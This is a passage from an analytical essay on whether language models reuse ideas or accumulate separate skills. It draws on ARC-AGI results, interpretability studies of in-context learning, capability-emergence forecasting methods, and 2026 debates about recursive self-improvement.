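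Other systems have solved nearly all of the harder set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous winner. The contest used puzzles that entrants had not seen, and *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the system ran offline, so it could not consult a larger model. Such results are impressive, but the score of a system built for one kind of puzzle does not reflect the human work that went into building it. Such a system may also be unable to do anything else.

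### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. At each step, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number people took on their first attempt. A player gets 100 percent by finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

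At first, language models were very bad at reusing ideas on unfamiliar problems. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent by December.

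Those scores are from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. It lets a model keep notes from one step to the next. Scores are much higher with another harness, the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning between steps.

| Test | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | Vakde's small transformer | 44% | $0.67 for the whole run |
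| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | Case and Danger's program | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | Yi-Chia Chen's contest entry | 91.25% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole run |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole run |
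| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the software, but this is only partly right. The adapter lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, as any person playing the game would, and includes no instructions on how to play. It seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing models with people, although the standard harness is fairer for comparing developers with one another.

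GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. With the standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent and cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished in fewer moves. Chollet's definition emphasises how much experience is needed in a new environment, and by that measure the model was at least as efficient as people. It was less efficient in terms of money, since people can play a few dozen simple games without thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

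ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. These notes come close to an effective theory, since they describe the game with a few variables and rules instead of 4,096 coloured squares. Researchers can read them in the model's working text without a probe. They could test whether the notes guide the model's play by changing one rule and seeing whether the moves change to match.

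Zeng and colleagues had built a similar method into a harness two months earlier. Their software made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games without this harness and 95.35 percent with it, although games with low scores got a second run and the better result counted. The harness gave the model this method but left it to work out the rules of each game. GPT-6 Astra appears to have needed less help coming up with the method.

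The games may have been less new to the later models. The format and the public games were available from March, so developers had months to train models on similar games. Such training would count as experience in Chollet's formula, and we can't tell from a score how much of it a model has had.

### Analogies from the physical world

The ARC-AGI puzzles are designed not to require knowledge of the world, so they do not test whether a solver can apply an idea from one subject to another. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) keeps the coloured grids but bases 200 puzzles on real objects and processes. In one, blue squares stand for cold water, red for hot water and teal for ice. The ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the number of squares stays the same. Another is based on Kepler's second law, by which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

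People got 58 percent of the puzzles exactly right on a single attempt, or 69 percent if small colouring errors are ignored. The best model, GPT 5.2, solved 48 percent with 12 attempts at each puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved 29 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 only 7 percent. Finding the right analogy seemed to help. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini named the analogy correctly every time and solved two-thirds of them, while GPT 5.2 never named it and solved none.

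These models date from late 2025, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3. Chen and colleagues also left each model at its default reasoning level, which may explain some of the very low scores. The test matches the idea of emergent intelligence better than the other tests do, and running it on the newest models would be more informative than another one-point gain on ARC-AGI-2.

Only one of the six people who tried the Kepler puzzle solved it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the others may have forgotten the law or never learned it. That fits Kilov's view that analogy depends on knowing the subject. But someone who had never heard of Kepler could still solve the puzzle by noticing that the purple area stays the same size, as Kepler did with the planets.

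### Old ideas in new proofs

Open problems in mathematics avoid one weakness of benchmarks, because a model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knew. One example is the unit distance problem, whose solution joined two areas of mathematics. Mathematicians especially admire such connections, as when an idea from topology solves a problem in geometry.

In the Quanta Magazine interview, the mathematician Steven Strogatz offered a less flattering explanation. A system that has read everything can look for many possible connections and will occasionally get lucky. For example, a system that knew 200 techniques could try all 19,900 pairs and find the useful one without any sense of which looked promising. A mathematician might reach the same pair on the third attempt because the two problems seemed alike, and the finished proofs could be identical.

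Only the second solver would be doing more with less, so the amount of searching matters more here than the result. That is why Mitchell asked how many wrong paths the model had taken. The answer would probably fall between the two extremes. Even 200 techniques are far too few to cover mathematics, and each pairing can go wrong in countless ways, so blind search would be hopeless on most problems. A model that succeeds must have some way of ranking its ideas, and ranking them well is a large part of what people mean by seeing an analogy.

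A machine's finished proof is still evidence about the ideas in it. If mathematicians can understand the proof, shorten it and use parts of it elsewhere, it must contain ideas compact enough to pass on, as Krakauer and colleagues expect of human solutions. An impenetrable list of cases would suggest that the proof lacks such ideas.

The most famous result of the year is just as hard to interpret. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The organisers of ARC Prize say that such work draws on the same abilities as their games: goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration. They also say that AI learned during the year to work exhaustively through open problems once someone had stated them formally. That description suggests a system that is very good at searching at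 least as much as one that draws analogies.

Mitchell doubts that success in mathematics must carry over to other fields. She compared it to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much elsewhere. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems also write software and answer questions about history. Still, mathematics is unusual because machines can check proofs, which makes training and search much easier than in fields where nobody can be sure which answers are right.

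### What transfer means after training on everything

Five years before the interview, Mitchell used an Atari game to explain why AI systems could not transfer what they learned. A program that played brilliantly had to relearn the game if someone moved the paddle up a few pixels. She accepts that this criticism no longer applies in the same way. She finds transfer hard to define for language models because they have trained on so much that "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything".

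Researchers usually ask whether a question is in distribution, meaning similar to the training data, or out of distribution. Outsiders can't answer that when developers keep the training data secret. Chollet's formula for intelligence has the same problem because it divides by experience. A model that has seen 10,000 similar puzzles deserves much less credit for solving a new one than a model that has seen none, and people who don't know how many it has seen can't calculate its intelligence.

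Researchers can study transfer despite this uncertainty. They can train a model on data they control, as they did with Othello and the orbits of planets, or write a new test after a model's training has ended. They can also look inside the model to see whether it uses the same mechanism for two different problems. That would be evidence of reuse even if the model had seen both problems in training, just as a mathematician who uses the inverse square law for both sound and gravity is reusing one idea even though they learned about both from textbooks.

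### Can a prompt reorganise a model?

Krakauer and colleagues emphasize one form of fast learning, in which a person understands an explanation and can immediately use it. As evidence, they cite Courellis and colleagues (2024), who recorded individual neurons in neurosurgical patients. The patients learned which response went with each of several pictures. From time to time, without warning, the correct responses all switched to a second set. Someone who has understood this can tell from one surprising result that the correct responses for the other pictures have changed too.

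In patients who could make that inference, neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, represented the hidden context separately from the picture, so a researcher could read off the context in the same way whichever picture the patient was looking at. In neural network terms, the context had become a summary variable. The arrangement was similar whether patients worked out the structure by trial and error or learned it from verbal instructions. The instructions took only minutes, and Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has yet demonstrated a change of this kind in a language model.

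Courellis and colleagues measured the activity of neurons, not the strength of the connections between them. The fair counterpart in a language model is its activations, which a prompt changes even though it leaves the weights unchanged. The comparison depends on whether the prompt changes the activations in an organised way.

*In-Context Learning of Representations* (2024), by Core Francisco Park and colleagues, found that a language model can learn new relationships between familiar words from its prompt. The researchers placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" on an imaginary grid and gave the model a long list of words produced by moving at random from neighbour to neighbour. The prompt never described the grid. With a short list, the model's activations reflected the ordinary meanings of the words. As the list grew, the activations changed fairly suddenly to match the grid, so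 that neighbouring words had similar activations. When the researchers instead arranged the days of the week in a new order around a ring, the activations reflected the new order as well as the usual one.

This is a new coarse-graining that formed without any training, in a model that was modest by today's standards. An important difference from the hippocampus experiment is that the model needed a long series of examples, which is closer to trial and error than to an explanation, while the patients needed only a few sentences.

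Examples may also work by strengthening a mechanism the model already has. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) traces the circuit that small language models use to follow abstract patterns such as A-B-A, in which the third item repeats the first. The first stage of the circuit converts the items into abstract symbols, the second predicts the next symbol, and the third retrieves the item that symbol stands for. According to the paper, the circuit exists before the model receives any examples, and more examples make it stronger.

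To test whether this was specific to repetition, the researchers ran the same analysis on Webb and colleagues' letter strings. They copied activations between prompts that called for the next letter of the alphabet and prompts that called for the previous one, and measured how much the answer shifted. After two examples, the models mastered the next-letter rule in most cases, but the previous-letter rule was much harder. With two examples of that rule, one model always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed first letter right only 24 percent of the time.

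If one circuit serves both kinds of pattern, it would be a small but direct example of emergent intelligence as defined here, because the network would be efficiently adapting an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. But the patterns are very simple, and a circuit for short strings is not comparable to the inverse square law. A test closer to the hippocampus experiment would be to explain a hidden rule to a model in one sentence, then check whether its activations take the same shape as they do after hundreds of examples.

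## What each view predicts about further capability gains

If a language model reuses ideas, each new subject should take less training to learn than the one before, whereas if it stores separate skills, each should take about as much or more. Krakauer and colleagues, Kilov, and supporters of the compression argument have published few such forecasts, but their views imply quite different ones.

### Three sets of predictions

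Krakauer and colleagues state two predictions about capabilities. One is that many abilities of language models will exceed human ones. The other concerns problems with no elegant solution, which yield only to brute force. They suggest that there may be a great many of these, and that language models will be extremely useful for them, as SAT solvers are. (A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make a long logical formula true.)

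The remaining predictions are inferences. A system that learns each skill separately should improve where developers supply data, computing power and a training target, and stay weak where examples are scarce. Each new domain would add to the total cost, and the cost per domain would probably rise too, because developers tend to start with domains with plenty of data and answers that are easy to check.

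Supporters of the compression argument expect better predictors to generalise better, but they rarely say how far or how much training this would take. If lower loss comes from compact internal models that each cover many cases, skills should transfer to domains nobody trained for. Each new skill should also take less training, since the network will already have learned most of the concepts involved.

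Kilov states that a collection of separate experts might amount to general intelligence, so on his view a lack of unifying ideas does not limit how capable models can become. He should otherwise expect progress to be uneven and to require a lot of data, as should someone who thinks that models only accumulate capabilities.

| | Models only accumulate capabilities | Scaling builds compact models | Intelligence is accumulation anyway |
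|---|---|---|---|
| Where gains appear | Where developers supply data, compute and a target (inferred) | Also in domains nobody trained for (inferred) | Where developers supply data, compute and a target (inferred) |
| Cost of each new domain | Steady or rising (inferred) | Falling (inferred) | Steady or rising (inferred) |
| How far it can go | Beyond people in many abilities (stated), but not to intelligence (inferred) | Machines much more intelligent than people, perhaps soon (Hinton states this) | Possibly general intelligence (Kilov states this) |

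The amount of training a model needs for its next skill is a better guide than its total training to whether it is learning separate skills or shared ideas. Suppose each separate skill takes 3 units of training, while shared ideas take 10 units to acquire and then 1 more for each skill that uses them. Two skills take 6 units if they are separate and 12 if they share ideas. The totals are equal at five skills, and at twenty they are 60 and 30. Early on, then, a model that was building shared ideas could look less efficient, even though its next skill would take only 1 unit instead of 3.

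### Two forecasters and one curve

On a hypothetical benchmark with ten subjects, the best score has risen from 40 to 55 to 70 percent in two years. Ada thinks models accumulate separate skills, while Ben thinks they build compact internal models. Both expect about 80 percent next year, and both give a 70 percent chance to a score between 75 and 85. Ada expects the gain because developers are buying more practice problems in all ten subjects, and Ben expects it because the models' grasp of the underlying ideas is improving. A score of 81 would not help show who is right, because both gave that range the same probability.

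Now a committee invents a legal system after the model has finished training and writes a twenty-page rulebook for it, with no solved cases. Ada expects the model to score 15 percent with only the rulebook, and thinks developers would need 20,000 solved cases to raise that to 70 percent. Ben expects 60 percent with only the rulebook, and thinks 1,000 cases would be enough to reach 70. For a second invented system, Ada again expects developers to need 20,000 cases, while Ben expects them to need fewer than 1,000.

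Suppose Ada gives a model a 10 percent chance of scoring above 50 on a new kind of task, and Ben gives it a 60 percent chance. An onlooker who started at even odds between them should favour Ben by 6 to 1 if the score is above 50, and Ada by 9 to 4 if it is 50 or below. One small test of this kind can therefore provide better evidence about who is right than several years of results on a trend they both predicted.

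In practice, Ada could dispute the result by objecting that the model had read thousands of real legal codes and that the invented one resembled them. So she and Ben would need to agree beforehand on how different the invented code had to be from real ones.

A deeper problem with deriving Ada's 15 percent is that, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has a theory of which tasks require a network to reorganise. If the model did well on the invented system, Ada could decide that the task had never required reorganisation. Ben could similarly attribute any failure to a loss that has not yet fallen far enough. Until someone develops that theory, neither view rules out very much about any particular task.

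### Predicting when an ability will appear

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of predicting when models will acquire a given ability, whatever the mechanism. One approach uses loss instead of size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems), every model began to improve only when its loss fell to about 2.2. Models with equal loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for longer or large and trained more briefly.

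A developer who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate roughly how much training a model needs to cross it. But no one can locate the threshold until they see a model cross it. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to one body of text, one tokenization method and one network design.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to estimate the threshold from models that have not reached it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. It lets a weaker model succeed, so the threshold moves to a higher loss, and more examples move it further. They fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data and fitted the formula

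E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which success begins, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the threshold for a model that nobody has fine-tuned.

Snell and colleagues' estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four benchmarks they tried. To see how early the method would work, they repeated it with progressively weaker models. On two benchmarks, it correctly predicted the ability from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability emerged, but on the other two it needed about half. They compare this with OpenAI's forecasts, which extended over a 1,000-fold range of compute but were for tasks on which models had already begun to improve.

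They also estimated that LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of the problems, and they had no larger one on which to check the estimate.

Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability the network already has, which is the question that divides Ada and Ben. Fine-tuning also needs examples of the task, so it could not have produced a forecast for the invented legal system.

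Later work has made forecasting from loss look less dependable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that most tasks have no predictable scaling law, and that a law found in one setting can fail when the training text or the task changes. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that experiments on small models alone can never show that their results extend to large ones; that requires training and testing a large model.

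One response is to measure something closer to the task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave a model an expert's written solution and recorded, for each token, how highly the model ranked it and how uncertain the model was. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps once it has read the earlier ones. The researchers combined 80 such statistics and used them to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning tests that they had not used to choose the combination. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, they forecast accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute with about half the error of existing methods. But like fine-tuning, their method works only where somebody can already supply solutions.

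The order in which abilities appear may be easier to predict than the dates. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed models from four families through training on 91 simple tasks. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.81. Models usually learned separate skills before tasks that combined two of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then writing it in capitals.

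They could also predict how a model's score on a combined task would change during training without testing it on that task. They compared the model's internal activity on the combined task with its activity on other tasks, and assumed that similar activity meant similar progress. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Ben could cite the result as evidence that skills share parts. But knowing the parts was not always enough, because scores on many combinations that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training.

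It may not be possible to predict exactly when a model will gain a capability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how small public models, trained from ten random seeds at each size, learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely even among models of the same size.

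Each success coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the network draws information from. The researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into a version of the model saved just before the ability appeared, and that version gained most of the ability. This result is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because it links a jump in performance to an internal structure that produces it.

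If such structures form in stages, an early stage can serve as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked heads that draw on the previous token, which a model needs before it can continue repeated sequences. In four of five sets of public models, these heads gave an earlier warning than loss, even though the researchers used hindsight to choose the best possible loss threshold. In one other model, the heads had formed after 8 billion tokens of training and the ability by 12 billion, while in another the figures were 1 billion and 21 billion. So the warning can be reliable but give little idea of when the ability will appear. The method also requires researchers to know the mechanism in advance, which they don't for most of the abilities people care about.

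### How recent forecasts did

Most published forecasts of AI progress extend trends in scores, revenue or the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

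Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better results for a different group, whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the outcomes.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% by the end of 2025 (median, Epoch AI) | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% by the end of 2025 (median, Epoch AI) | 72.6% |
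| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

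Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, when he was more optimistic than most. He attributes the error to not knowing whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and to thinking about percentage points in the wrong way.

The statistical model that Ho and colleagues use to compare benchmarks helps to explain the second mistake. They assume that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

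where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α sets how steeply scores rise. If capability grows at a steady rate, the score climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100 percent. The natural unit of progress on such a curve is the logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). FrontierMath's rise from 2 to 40 percent is a step of 3.5 in these units, and the rise from 40 to 94 percent is a step of 3.2. The spectacular gain of 2026 was thus no larger than the one before it. By contrast, once OpenAI's o3 model had reached 24 percent, a forecast of 32 percent allowed for a further step of only 0.4.

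METR's time horizon has a similar structure. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Suppose a model has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work. To finish a three-hour task 80 percent of the time, it can make a fatal mistake only about once in 800 minutes. For a six-hour task, the limit is about once in 1,600 minutes. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate falls by a steady percentage each year, the horizon grows exponentially. This calculation leaves out real models' ability to notice and correct mistakes, but it shows that the horizon can lengthen rapidly without any new kind of ability.

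The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. AI solved such a problem in September 2026. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most people, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

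### What fast progress is evidence for

The shared benchmark example can include a third forecaster, Cleo, who thought progress was about to stall and gave only a 7 percent chance to a score between 75 and 85. The actual score of 81 is ten times as likely on Ada's view or Ben's as on Cleo's, which makes her position much harder to defend but leaves the odds between Ada and Ben unchanged. Similarly, the record of 2025 and 2026 is strong evidence against the view that gains would be slow, but hardly any evidence against the view that separate skills would accumulate quickly because developers were spending enormous sums on them.

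The pattern of gains is more informative than their speed, and on balance it fits Ada's view. Progress was fastest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers. It was uneven even within mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, notes that models have made the most progress on tasks with a checkable result, such as finding counterexamples. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that models can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. This pattern also fits the prediction by Krakauer and colleagues about problems that require brute force, although many of the new proofs also connect distant ideas.

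Models' weak spots fit the accumulation view less neatly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems solving expert-level problems but struggling to count the objects in a picture. If scarce data were the only obstacle, counting should have been easy, because pictures of objects are abundant and a program can generate countless labelled examples. Developers may not have made counting a target. That explanation is consistent with accumulation, but it also shows how easily the view can be adjusted to fit a case that seems to contradict it.

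Ben's best evidence is that models tend to improve at many things together. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single number for capability, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results that number accounted for about 81 percent of the variation in scores. This would be expected if a few general ideas lay behind most abilities. But newer models usually have more compute and more data for every subject, so separate skills would also improve together. The exceptions seem to reflect developers' priorities. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

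Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by holding training on a subject constant and checking whether scores on it still rise as models improve in other subjects. Developers could do this by leaving one subject out of training in successive models. Outsiders can't do it with public scores because they rarely know what each model was trained on.

### Patel and Erdil

In November 2026, two well-informed observers drew very different conclusions from the same recent gains. Patel, a podcaster, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation Patel hosted, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an explosive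 improvement in AI over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and the other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, disagree mainly about how likely a feedback loop is. Better AI would do better AI research, producing still better AI, even with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks the evidence is too thin to give it a high probability. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

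Patel bases his forecast on narrow skill at AI research, not on current models already being generally intelligent. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models already excel, because researchers can check quickly whether a change lowers the loss on new text. A model can therefore try many ideas and keep those that work. This narrow skill could then lead to learning methods that work everywhere, as happened with the transformer, which its inventors designed for translation.

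He has some evidence for the early steps. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, probably mostly because it used AI. The step from there to experts in every field is much less certain. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, and cited how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

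Patel's forecast combines Ada's idea with Ben's. Models would accumulate skill at AI research until they found a method that let their successors learn from far less data. He could be right about the date even if Krakauer and colleagues are right about every existing model.

Erdil is cautious about dates, but he isn't sceptical about transfer either. He expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Steam's games range from chess to farming simulators, and new ones come out every day. The prediction would therefore be a good test of transfer if researchers used only games released after a model's training and recorded how long it played each one. Ada would have a strong case if the hundredth unfamiliar game took as much practice as the first, and Ben would have one if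 it took a tenth as much.
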